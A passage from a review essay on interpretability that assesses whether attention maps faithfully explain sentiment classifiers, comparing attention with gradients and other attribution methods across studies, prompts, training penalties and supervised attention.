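| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
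| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

On SST-2, attention is a little better than chance for most models, and under replacement only Qwen and Mistral exceed 55%. The published confidence intervals for other results extend about two to six points either way. If the SST-2 intervals are similarly wide, the 53.2% for the two Llama models could be due to chance.

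Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%. This threshold is low because at 60% the chosen tokens fail to beat 40% of random sets. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the chosen tokens do, so tokens that narrowly beat every random set get 100%.

The IMDB results are much better for four or five of the models. But the top fifth of the tokens in a 179-token review is about 36 tokens. A win rate of 94.9% shows that these 36 as a group preserve the prediction better than 36 random ones, but it is weak evidence about the two or three darkest tokens that a reader would notice.

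### Why the verdict changes

Deleting words leaves text unlike anything the model normally processes, so the broken language itself may cause part of the change in output. Replacing them keeps the length the same, but the new words can also affect the prediction. If a replacement puts "awful" next to "gorgeous", the score may fall even though "gorgeous" was the right word to keep. Basu and Chakraborty exclude a list of words associated with the labels, and they checked 490 filled-in texts for any that got through. They found some in 3.7% of the texts. The win rate for those texts differed from the rate for the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

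In three of the 14 sentiment comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the win rate reached 55%, the lowest value that Basu and Chakraborty count as positive evidence. The win rate fell below 55% for GPT-2 and DeepSeek on SST-2 and rose above it for Llama 3.1 on IMDB. For Llama 3.2 on IMDB, the evidence was positive with both methods, but the win rate was 71.3% with one and 91.8% with the other, which would give a reader very different impressions of the map.

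Their explanation for IMDB is that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while replacement preserves its length. This can't be the whole explanation, since the random sets suffer the same damage. Deletion must also reduce the difference between good and bad choices of which tokens to keep. Perhaps 36 random tokens from a film review usually include a few opinion words, and these are enough for the label when the other words are deleted. When the other words are instead replaced with 143 irrelevant ones, a set with more opinion words would have a clearer advantage.

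Basu and Chakraborty also tried a third way of removing tokens, replacing them with "unknown word" or padding markers, but left it out of the main comparison because the results were so different. On 100 SST-2 sentences, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the other tokens were deleted but only about 13% when they were replaced with markers. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate output from a model that never learned to handle such markers. Ties may also contribute, because a tie does not count as a win.

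They recommend reporting both deletion and replacement and treating the difference between their results as uncertainty. By that standard, attention passes convincingly for Qwen on IMDB, but the result for Llama 3.1 on IMDB is inconclusive.

Both versions of the test put punctuation at a disadvantage. Suppose a head takes the sentiment of a clause from the comma after it. If the test deletes the clause but keeps the comma, the model recalculates the comma's hidden state, which no longer contains the clause's sentiment. The comma then looks useless, although the head relied on it in the original review. The test therefore measures whether attention finds the important words, which is what most readers want from a map, but not whether it correctly describes where the heads get their information.

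### Gradients that do worse than random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty ran the same test on gradient attribution. Under deletion, its win rates on SST-2 ranged from 40.5% to 56.0% and were below 50% for five of the seven models. Attention did better for all seven. On IMDB, the win rates for gradient attribution ranged from 42.6% to 91.4%, and it did worse than random tokens for two models.

In the SST-2 failures, high gradients often fell on function words at the start of a sentence. For Llama 3.1, gradients ranked "a" first in the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" sentence and in texts about a "tender, heartfelt drama" and something "fast, funny, enjoyable". All three choices did worse than every random set. Early words may get high gradients partly because every later token in a GPT-type model can attend to them, so a small change there can affect the rest of the text.

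This matters for Jain and Wallace's comparison, which treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention. If a model's gradients pick out "a", an attention map that highlights "gorgeous" should disagree with them. But Jain and Wallace tested LSTMs, and bad gradients in Llama do not show that the gradients in those LSTMs were bad. Their other evidence, from deleting words and shuffling attention weights, does not depend on gradients.

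An independent study supports attention more clearly but is less damning about gradients. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used attention from the last layer only, with 2,000 texts from each collection. They removed the highest-ranked tokens first, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the label changed. They then did the reverse, adding the highest-ranked tokens first. A good ranking gives a high number in the removal test and a low one in the addition test:

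| Ranking | Removal, SST-2 | Removal, IMDB | Addition, SST-2 | Addition, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: attention | 0.331 | 0.257 | 0.182 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: gradients | 0.274 | 0.168 | 0.222 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: random | 0.287 | 0.177 | 0.258 | 0.172 |
| Mistral 7B: attention | 0.355 | 0.272 | 0.186 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B: gradients | 0.283 | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.106 |
| Mistral 7B: random | 0.290 | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.185 |

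Attention beats both alternatives in every column. Gradients are no better than random when Huang and Chan remove tokens, but clearly better when they add them. Addition is closer to Basu and Chakraborty's test, which also measures whether the top tokens are enough for the prediction, so the two studies' results for gradients partly conflict. Huang and Chan used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, while Basu and Chakraborty used the base version, and the tests differ in other ways too. Bastings and colleagues also found with BERT that different kinds of gradient can give very different results.

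### Tests that keep tokens by chance

Huang and Chan's main method keeps each token with a probability that depends on its importance score, then measures how far the model's output shifts. This is less abrupt than removing a fixed number of tokens. An earlier version of the test let some methods keep more text than others. In IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention scores only 17, which favoured random scores. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

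With this correction, attention was better than random at keeping enough evidence for the prediction on SST-2 and IMDB in both small models. When the highly scored tokens were removed instead, attention still beat random on IMDB but did worse than random on SST-2 for both models. The words left in a short SST-2 sentence may be enough to predict the label, or attention may have missed some of the evidence.

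They also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times the size of the largest model in Basu and Chakraborty's word-level test. Attention ranked first or second among eight methods on both collections, whether the test kept or removed the important tokens. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, which they compressed to fit on a single processor.

In another experiment on the small models, Huang and Chan froze the attention weights from the original text, so that removing a token could affect the output only through the vectors. Averaged over five datasets, several methods now did better than attention, and they conclude that some words with high attention have little effect on the output. This would be expected if those words' vectors are short. The sentiment results were mixed. For Llama on IMDB, attention was the best of the nine methods on both measures,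 but for Mistral on SST-2 it did far worse than random on one of them.

### BERT gives a different ranking

Basu and Chakraborty report BERT separately, with 100 random sets per text and different summary figures. Sufficiency is a measure of how well the kept tokens preserve the prediction. The percentage is the share of texts in which they did significantly better than random tokens:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
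|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 / 11.4% | 0.182 / 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.492 / 0% | 0.149 / 0% |
| Attention | 0.398 / 0% | 0.385 / 33.2% |
| Gradients | 0.394 / 0% | 0.519 / 57.4% |

On IMDB, gradients do better than attention, though the reverse is true for most of the newer models. On SST-2, the two are about equal and LIME is well ahead of both. So attention does not always beat gradients for transformers.

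A method can score 0% even if it has strong results on some texts. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value for one text is 1/101, or about 0.01. Basu and Chakraborty then correct for testing many texts at once. If the correction covers all 500 texts in a collection, at least 50 of them must reach that minimum before any can count as significant, so a method that beat every random set on only 40 texts would still score 0%. The 0% for attention on SST-2 therefore means that strong results were too rare to count as significant, though there may have been some.

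A small study of DistilBERT also favours a gradient-based method over attention. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared explanations for SST-2 and found that integrated gradients highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, often highlighted the opening marker, function words and punctuation. But Kancharla judged the methods largely by whether the highlighted words made sense to a person, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

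### The effect of the prompt

A language model's prediction depends on how the prompt describes the task, and so does the win rate. Basu and Chakraborty tried five prompts for SST-2 with GPT-2:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52% | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Minimal | 59% | 43.4% | 55.2% |
| Question | 72% | 47.3% | 46.3% |
| Completion | 64% | 67.5% | 64.6% |
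| Quoted review | 74% | 60.3% | 50.3% |

Attention has its best win rate with the standard prompt, but GPT-2's accuracy with that prompt is barely better than chance. An explanation can correctly identify the words that push a bad classifier towards its answer, so we can learn little from a high win rate for GPT-2 about how attention behaves in a model that can do the task. On IMDB, the accuracies were 42%, 20% and 2%, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable label, and attention's win rate varied from 34.8% to 75.4%.

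The choice of prompt can therefore change the conclusion as much as the choice between deletion and replacement. Even with the standard prompt, GPT-2's attention had win rates of 72.7% on SST-2 and 60.2% on IMDB in the prompt test, but 60.6% and 44.0% in the main comparison. For French reviews with a fifth of the tokens kept, its win rate is 15.8% in one table and 49.0% in another. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is the weakest model in the comparison, so newer models' results may be more stable. Until someone repeats the prompt test on them, differences of ten points between models in the main table deserve little confidence.

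### Averaged heads and missing models

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so averaging combines 1,024 sets of weights for each token that attends to the text. Attention sinks in many heads could hide a few heads that focus on "gorgeous", so a low win rate for the average doesn't rule out a useful map somewhere in the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats heads as separate sources of evidence and learns how much each should count, because simple averages can be inaccurate. Huang and Chan's better results with the last layer also suggest that averaging can hide useful weights, although their tests differ too much from Basu and Chakraborty's to isolate its effect.

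Neither study measured attention in a frontier model. Both need access to attention weights and gradients, which companies generally do not provide for closed models. Basu and Chakraborty did test some frontier models by removing steps from their written reasoning, but that does not show whether the models' attention explains their predictions. The available results also do not show a simple effect of model size, since Qwen with 7 billion parameters has much higher win rates than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

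### How good are the tests themselves?

Tests of faithfulness can also be wrong. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that different measures could give conflicting results for the same explanations. It proposed judging a measure by how often it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations, which requires pairs where the more faithful one is already known.

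Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such pairs for written explanations by changing what a model treats as fact. For example, one version of a model is changed to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first version. They tested seven measures of faithfulness with two models on four tasks. No measure beat the score expected from guessing, 0.50, in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable measure, which paraphrases the explanation, was significantly better than guessing in five of them.

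These measures apply to sentences a model writes about its own answer, so their failure does not show that win rates for attention are wrong. Some of the failures may also come from edits that did not work. In the analogy task, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time. But the measures share one problem with deletion. A measure that cuts an explanation short scored 0.752 for one model and 0.416 for the other on the same fact-checking task, and Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the models were reacting to unfamiliar, truncated text.

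Basu and Chakraborty check their own test by comparing deletion with replacement. The results agree that gradients fail when they pick "a", and also agree on a few cases that Basu and Chakraborty call genuinely faithful, such as Qwen on IMDB. However, their evidence that those cases are faithful is largely the high win rate itself, so a planted cue would be a better check.

### Faithful tokens and the words people choose

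If faithful explanations also tended to highlight the words that people consider important, readers could judge an attention map's faithfulness by eye. Basu and Chakraborty looked for this link on e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify each label. They measured overlap as the number of tokens chosen by both the model and people, divided by the number chosen by either. If the map highlights two tokens and people mark three, with one in common, the overlap is 1/4.

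For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 for both attention and gradients. Each result is based on 351 to 493 texts, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 most of the time, so a weaker correlation is possible. Random variation in each text's win rate would also make a real correlation look smaller.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found a similar mismatch in BERT and BART, another transformer, on tasks that involved comparing sentences and checking facts. Explanations that score single tokens, including attention, beat random choices both when the researchers kept the top tokens and when they removed them. Yet random tokens were often a closer match to the words that people had marked.

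Neither study therefore tests this link for sentiment, where it may be stronger. A person would probably mark "gorgeous" in a film review, and that word alone may be enough for the model to predict a positive label. In a sentence pair, the label depends on how the two sentences relate, and a few words kept from each may not preserve that relation, even if a person would mark those words.

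## Can training make attention point at the words that matter?

The words that matter in a review can be the words a classifier uses or the words a person would highlight. The conicity penalty, random attention pretraining, task-scaling and word-level training objectives are meant to make attention match the words the classifier uses. Supervised attention is meant to match the words people highlight. Success at one doesn't guarantee the other, since Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between faithfulness and human agreement in three language models.

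### A fixed score for every word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a score $q$ that stays the same in all reviews. The network multiplies each hidden state by this score as well as by the attention weight:

$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \, q_{x_t} h_t$$

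In the simplest version, training sets one number per word, and $q$ is that number times the sum of the components of the word's vector. The score depends only on the word, not on its neighbours. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which give each word a fixed weight and ignore word order.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this "task-scaling" with five encoders: two recurrent ones, one that covers only neighbouring words, BERT, and a network that processes each word separately. They ranked the words of each text in three ways and deleted them in order until the label changed. The table shows the average fraction of words they had to delete across the encoders, first without task-scaling and then with its simplest version. A lower number means a better ranking.

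| Ranking | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.31 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.10 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.17 → 0.07 |

Task-scaling helped much more when the ranking included the gradient. Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the top word and measured how often the label changed. Task-scaling made plain attention worse on this test, lowering the rate from 16.7% to 12.5% of SST sentences and from 6.6% to 5.0% of IMDB reviews. With weight times gradient, the rate rose from 24.1% to 29.4% on SST and from 10.3% to 12.0% on IMDB.

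This is because, with a linear output layer, token $t$ now contributes $a_t \, q_{x_t} (\theta \cdot h_t)$ to the result. The gradient with respect to $a_t$ is proportional to $q_{x_t}(\theta \cdot h_t)$, so multiplying it by the weight gives the whole contribution. With task-scaling, an attention map leaves out $q$ as well as $\theta \cdot h_t$. If "superb" and "film" both have a weight of 0.3 but scores of 5 and 0.1, the map shades them equally. Users of this method should therefore display the product of the gradient and the weight, which can be negative, instead of the attention weights.

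The benefit was largest for the encoders that mix information across words most. On average over five datasets, three of them unrelated to sentiment, the fraction for weight times gradient fell from 0.52 to 0.29 for BERT and from 0.44 to 0.20 for the LSTM, but only from 0.17 to 0.15 for the word-only network. Prediction quality hardly fell. With the most common form of attention, F1 on SST rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for the LSTM and fell from 0.90 to 0.88 for BERT.

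Part of the improvement probably comes from a change in the classifier itself. Integrated gradients, which does not use the attention map, also improved for BERT with this form of attention, from 0.51 to 0.25 on SST and from 0.43 to 0.16 on IMDB. Task-scaling seems to have produced classifiers whose labels depend on fewer words, which makes them easier to explain by several methods.

### Keeping the word in its hidden state

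In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder tried to stop a bidirectional LSTM from losing the word at each position. One of their methods, tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state and its word's vector:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Another method trains the network to classify and also to guess masked words, as BERT does in its own training. The network has to recover the words from the hidden states using the same fixed table of word vectors that supplies its input, which pulls the states towards those vectors. A simpler method, used for comparison, attaches each word's vector to its hidden state without changing the training objective.

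They then made the attention weights equal or shuffled them. Each cell gives the normal F1 in percent, followed by the change with equal weights and with shuffled weights:

| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 84.2 / −2.8 / −5.0 | 88.3 / −10.0 / −13.4 |
| Word vector attached | 83.7 / −1.9 / −4.7 | 88.3 / −10.2 / −14.0 |
| Tying | 83.5 / −7.0 / −18.0 | 87.1 / −56.2 / −43.3 |
| Guessing hidden words | 82.8 / −5.9 / −15.6 | 87.5 / −22.8 / −26.5 |

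Attaching the word's vector made almost no difference, presumably because the output layer could keep using the mixed part of the state. Tying made the predictions much more sensitive to the weights and lowered F1 by about one point. Equal weights then reduced F1 on IMDB by 56.2 points to about 31, which is worse than guessing. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the network probably classified most reviews as negative once equal weights had diluted the evidence.

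The hidden-word task worked less reliably than tying, which worked with both ways of calculating the scores. When the scores were calculated with the dot product, another common method, the hidden-word task made the network no more sensitive to shuffling than an ordinary LSTM on either collection.

Tutek and Šnajder also measured more directly where the network stores the sentiment. They passed each hidden state through the output layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. With the ordinary LSTM, nearly every token in one SST sentence gave almost the same probability as the whole sentence. With tying, the neutral words stayed close to 0.5. Over all correctly classified SST sentences, tying lowered the average probability per token from 0.71 to 0.59. Unlike conicity, this measures the states in the direction that affects the label. It shows that tying left less sentiment at neutral words,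 so attention weight on a full stop would have little effect on the prediction.

Still, they did not test whether deleting the heavily weighted words changes the label. Their definition of faithful attention also requires weight on the words a human reader would consider relevant, so it includes plausibility. A network that relied on full stops would fail that definition even if its attention map highlighted them. They call their methods an improvement but "by no means foolproof".

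### Attention and human reading

Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, compared ordinary attention weights with people's eye movements. Their data came from 12 people reading 400 SST sentences and 7 people labelling 392 texts from film reviews and Twitter. Cameras recorded how often and how long each reader's eyes rested on each word.

About half of the four most heavily weighted words in an SST sentence were also among the four that readers looked at most, compared with about 40% in the other collection. In SST, adjectives were 1.7 times as common among the four most heavily weighted words as in the sentences overall, and 1.9 times as common among the words with the most fixations. In the other collection, the ratios were 2.5 for attention and 1.6 for fixations. Random weights gave ratios near 1 in both collections.

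Attention weights and readers' gaze therefore both favour adjectives. But readers also look longer at long or unusual words, so the time they spend on "mesmerizing" reflects more than its importance for the verdict. Zhao and colleagues also ignored the sign of each sentence's correlation before averaging, so a sentence in which attention and gaze ranked the words in opposite orders would count as agreement. Even random weights had an average correlation of about 0.2 with attention.

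They found that adding an LSTM changed the distribution of the weights significantly, so they ran the comparison on networks without an encoder. Attention was already most faithful in these networks, and the results may not carry over to others.

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) compared attention with the words that people highlighted in Yelp restaurant reviews. According to WPI's *YELP-HAT Dataset* page, they examined which words people and networks selected, the parts of speech of those words, and how sentiment depended on context. Zhao and colleagues cite their finding that bidirectional recurrent networks had attention much like people's, while networks that read in only one direction did not.

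This finding is a reason not to use agreement with human judgments as a test of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace's LSTMs were bidirectional too, and their attention weights agreed only moderately with other measures of importance.

### Teaching attention what people highlight

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs to produce more plausible maps. They used the highlighted Yelp reviews, social media posts labelled for hate speech, and e-SNLI. Their training objective adds a term for the attention weights to the usual classification error:

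$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

They compared three versions of the attention term:

- **An entropy penalty** rewards the network for concentrating its weight on few words, without specifying which.
- **Human supervision** rewards overlap with the words people highlighted. It acts on each token's attention score separately, because highlights are yes-or-no choices while attention weights have to add up to 1.
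- **A word rule** pulls the weights towards nouns, verbs and adjectives. For reviews, each such word counts according to how often people highlighted it in the collection, so the rule still depends on human labels.

Plausibility was scored by how well the weights separated highlighted words from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. On Yelp, the word rule did best, ahead of human supervision. The networks approached 0.65, the rule's own score. Both methods made the maps more plausible without noticeably hurting classification on these reviews.

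The entropy penalty was harder to control. On e-SNLI, raising $\lambda$ to 0.06 reduced the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793 and left one darkly shaded word in each sentence of an example pair ("with" and "rug"). The Yelp results are inconsistent. The paper reports that plausibility improved in one experiment but not in a later one that included deeper encoders. Human supervision also lowered performance on e-SNLI, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the instructions given to the annotators.

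Adding LSTM layers improved the predictions but made plausible attention harder to achieve with every method. The group also saw little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention in BERT-like models.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only plausibility, and the success of the word rule shows that plausibility reveals little about faithfulness. If attention has learned to reproduce a list of words that people tend to highlight, "delicious" will be dark in the attention map because it is on the list. Two classifiers that rely on different evidence could learn the same map.

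### A plausible map with another route behind it

Supervised attention can teach a classifier to highlight the words people rely on, but its predictions may still depend on other tokens, because the hidden state at a word can carry information about them. This weakens the case for supervised attention, which is that a good classifier should rely on the same words as people do, so teaching it to attend to them should improve both the classifier and the map. Suppose nearly every positive review in the training data ends in an exclamation mark and nearly every negative one in a full stop. An LSTM can copy the final mark into the state at "superb", so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 3 there with an exclamation mark and −3 with a full stop. Human supervision puts a weight of 0.9 on "superb", and the other tokens add nothing to the score. "Superb acting!" then has a 0.94 probability of being positive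 and "Superb acting." has a probability of 0.06, although the map highlights "superb" in both.

Neither part of the training objective would do much to prevent this, because the labels in the training data are nearly all correct and the attention is where people want it. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* used similar training to keep attention off words that the model still relied on. Supervision has a better purpose, but it also constrains the attention weights without constraining what the hidden states contain.

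Supporters of supervision can reply that it also changes what the classifier learns. In Tang and colleagues' memory network, which has no encoder, moving weight to "uncomfortable" necessarily gave that word more influence. With an encoder, the effect is less certain, and one study found it in some cases but not in others.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to judge the relation between two things in a sentence, such as whether "socialized medicine" is good or bad for "Medicare". They also trained its attention to focus on the words that people had marked as the reason, in this case "hurt". Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, a corpus of good and bad effects, and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a corpus of opinions in news texts.

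To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn and noted which one lowered the model's confidence most. Then they counted how many words a reader would have to check to find it, starting with the most heavily weighted. For correct predictions on GFBF, supervision reduced this number from 8.5 to 2.0. Before supervision, words with larger weights than the most influential one had 78% of the attention, compared with about 50% for random weights, so the attention map was a worse guide to that word than random weights would be. Supervision with marked words for only 100 examples produced nearly all of the improvement.

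On MPQA, people also preferred the supervised maps, by 34.7% to 18.0% with the rest tied. But a reader going through the words in order of attention would have had to check 17 to find the most influential one, and the words ahead of it had 69% of the attention. Although the maps had become more plausible and the classifier more accurate, the maps were still worse than random at locating the most influential word.

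Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer highlights in MPQA are the cause. People marked phrases such as "dissatisfaction over", and the model may not need "over". This could explain some of the misplaced weight, but it hardly explains why so many words ranked above the most influential one. The test is also based on a single word, which is a strict standard if the evidence lies in a phrase.

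The GFBF result is good evidence that supervised attention can be faithful, but it doesn't show how it became so. The model may already have relied on "hurt", with supervision only moving the attention weight there, or supervision may have taught it to rely on "hurt". Checking how often the most influential word was one that people had marked, before and after supervision, would help distinguish these. A rise in that share would mean that the model had changed which words it relied on, while a share that was already high would mean that supervision had mainly moved the attention weights to those words.

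Planting a cue in the training data would test this more clearly. One could add exclamation marks to most of the positive training reviews, train one LSTM with its attention supervised by human highlights and another without, and test both on reviews where the mark contradicts the words. If supervision changes what the LSTM relies on, the supervised one should label many more of these reviews correctly. If both still label reviews by the exclamation mark, even though the supervised one's attention map highlights "dreadful", then supervision has improved the map but not the predictions.

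## What can an attention map still be used for?

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about attention because they expect different things from an explanation. Some want an explanation to identify the words responsible for the label, while others accept a reasonable account that may not be the only one.

### What an explanation has to do

Jain and Wallace set the stricter standard. Dark shading on "waste" in an attention map implies that the classifier called the review negative because of that word. That explanation is unjustified if very different weights would have given the same label. Jain and Wallace conclude that standard attention modules should not be treated as explanations. Their standard can be met, however. When they trained a network to detect diabetes in hospital notes, a few words were near-certain signs of the disease, and shuffling the weights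 on diabetic patients' notes changed the predictions a lot.

*Attention is not not Explanation* replies that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter note that researchers use "explanation" in different senses. In one sense, it is a plausible reconstruction of a decision, like the reasons people give for something they did earlier. Several such explanations can be acceptable at once, so a second set of weights doesn't discredit the first, and researchers should evaluate a map by asking people. In a stricter sense, an explanation identifies what was responsible for the prediction, and here they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense. They also regard attention as partly transparent because the weights are a readable step in the network's calculation.

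Whether a map counts as "an explanation" depends on why alternative attention weights exist. In "Dull plot, dreadful acting", either adjective may be enough for a negative label. A map that shades only "dull" is then incomplete but accurate, and Jain and Wallace allow that this may be acceptable in some settings. In their "waste" review, however, the alternative weights emphasised "was", which is no reason to dislike a film. So even if incomplete explanations are acceptable, one has to test whether the shaded word is enough for the label without the other words before using the map to describe the classifier.

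Jacovi and Goldberg object to the yes-or-no question. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. They also trace the usual tests to three assumptions that researchers seldom state:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries count against attention only if this is true.
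- A model makes similar decisions on similar texts only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights here.
- Some parts of a text matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Attention maps, like all heatmaps, depend on this.

All three assumptions are doubtful. Two networks can reach the same label by different routes, and the words in "not good" do not contribute independently. A map may therefore fail a test because the assumption behind the test is wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg leave others to define how faithful an explanation must be, and the 60% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty later chose shows how arbitrary such a threshold can be.

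### Attention or an attribution method?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered for a prediction. Most papers in the dispute address this question, usually for the benefit of a developer. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients were designed to answer it. They typically follow the whole calculation from the word vectors to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. They cite a study showing that even in translation, where attention maps first became popular, attribution methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

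Attention is convenient, but so are gradients, which take one line of code and one backward pass. LIME and SHAP (which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words) need far more computation, because they typically run the model on thousands of altered versions of a sentence. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) avoid this by training a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores from BERT's hidden states. They report more than 92% agreement with the original scores, in about a hundredth of the time and with a ten-thousandth of the computation. The small network presumably learns the original method's mistakes too, so this agreement doesn't show that its scores are correct.

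Attribution methods fit the developer's question better, as Bastings and Filippova argue, but they can still answer it badly. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on SST-2, attention did better than gradients for all seven language models. Theory is also a poor guide to choosing an attribution method. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if a word's vector changed, from saliency, how much the word actually contributed. They say the gradient alone measures sensitivity, and the gradient times the word's vector measures saliency. But in the planted-cue study that Bastings led a year later, the product was much worse than the length of the gradient at finding cues in BERT.

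Attention and gradients can also work together. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, judges that methods combining them generally perform better than attention alone. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes one that scores each weight as

$$a_t \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial a_t}\right)$$

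Suppose both adjectives in "charming but slow" have an attention weight of 0.4, and the gradients for a positive label are 0.5 for "charming" and −0.5 for "slow". Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative results to zero gives scores of 0.2 and 0, so "slow" no longer looks like a reason for the positive label.

For transformers, another option is attention flow, which treats the weights in all layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each input token to the output. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, cites a proof that attention flows, unlike raw attention weights, are Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

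### An unsettled debate

Bibal and colleagues complain that researchers from different areas have argued about attention without referring to one another's work. They also distinguish local explanations from global ones. Local explanations account for single predictions, and most of the dispute is about them. Global explanations describe how a model behaves in general, and attention has worked better for these, particularly with grammar. The BERT head that attends from objects to their verbs is an example. Knowing what such a head does is useful to someone studying BERT, but it doesn't explain why BERT classified a particular review as negative.

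Later work has not ended the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya still described the question as contested and argued for intervening in models instead of relying on correlations.

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual reading of attention maps in transformers: that the hidden state at each position still corresponds to its original token in the deeper layers, and that attention shows how meaningful content flows through the network. The first failed in GPT-2, which copied sentiment to the neutral word "movie", and the second fails for attention sinks, which receive a lot of weight but pass on almost nothing.

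### Matching the evidence to the use

An attention map needs the least supporting evidence when someone uses it only to decide what to test next. If the exclamation marks are dark, a developer can test them, and a wrong guess wastes an afternoon. The map doesn't have to be faithful for this use, only right often enough to be worth following up. But pale tokens may still need testing. In Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, a developer who tested only the dark tokens would have missed the articles that determined nearly every label.

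*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that attention weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong parts of its input. But a model's representation of a full stop may contain information from other words. If a classifier attends to full stops, a developer should change them and check whether the predictions change before retraining it.

Suppose a customer writes a complaint, a classifier labels it positive, and the company never replies. If she asks why, an attention map that shades the word "lovely" in her complaint would give her a believable answer. But the explanation has to be faithful for her complaint, not just on average across other reviews. The company could replace "lovely" with a neutral word and run the classifier again. If the label becomes negative, it can truthfully tell her that the complaint would have been labelled negative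 without that word. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) calls such comparisons with a closely related text contrastive explanations. If the label doesn't change, the company shouldn't cite "lovely" as the reason, however dark it is on the map.

Some uses of an attention map don't require it to show what the classifier relied on. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which attention trained on human highlights helped people finish a task faster than ordinary attention did. Such a map might also help an employee who has to skim hundreds of reviews, as long as the shaded words express each reviewer's opinion.

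An attention map is least suitable for certifying that a classifier ignores a feature such as the reviewer's gender. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* showed that people can manipulate attention to hide a model's reliance on a feature, and that this misled human evaluators into thinking a biased model did not rely on gender. Ordinary training can also hide this kind of reliance, as it did in the beer reviews. Certification requires changing the feature in enough texts to put a limit on how often it affects the prediction.

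### An audit of exclamation marks

Suppose a company's classifier gives exclamation marks a lot of attention, and a developer suspects that it treats them as a sign of praise. Zhou and colleagues point out that a suspected cue is easy to test by comparing predictions with and without it. Attribution methods are needed mainly because nobody can think of every cue in advance.

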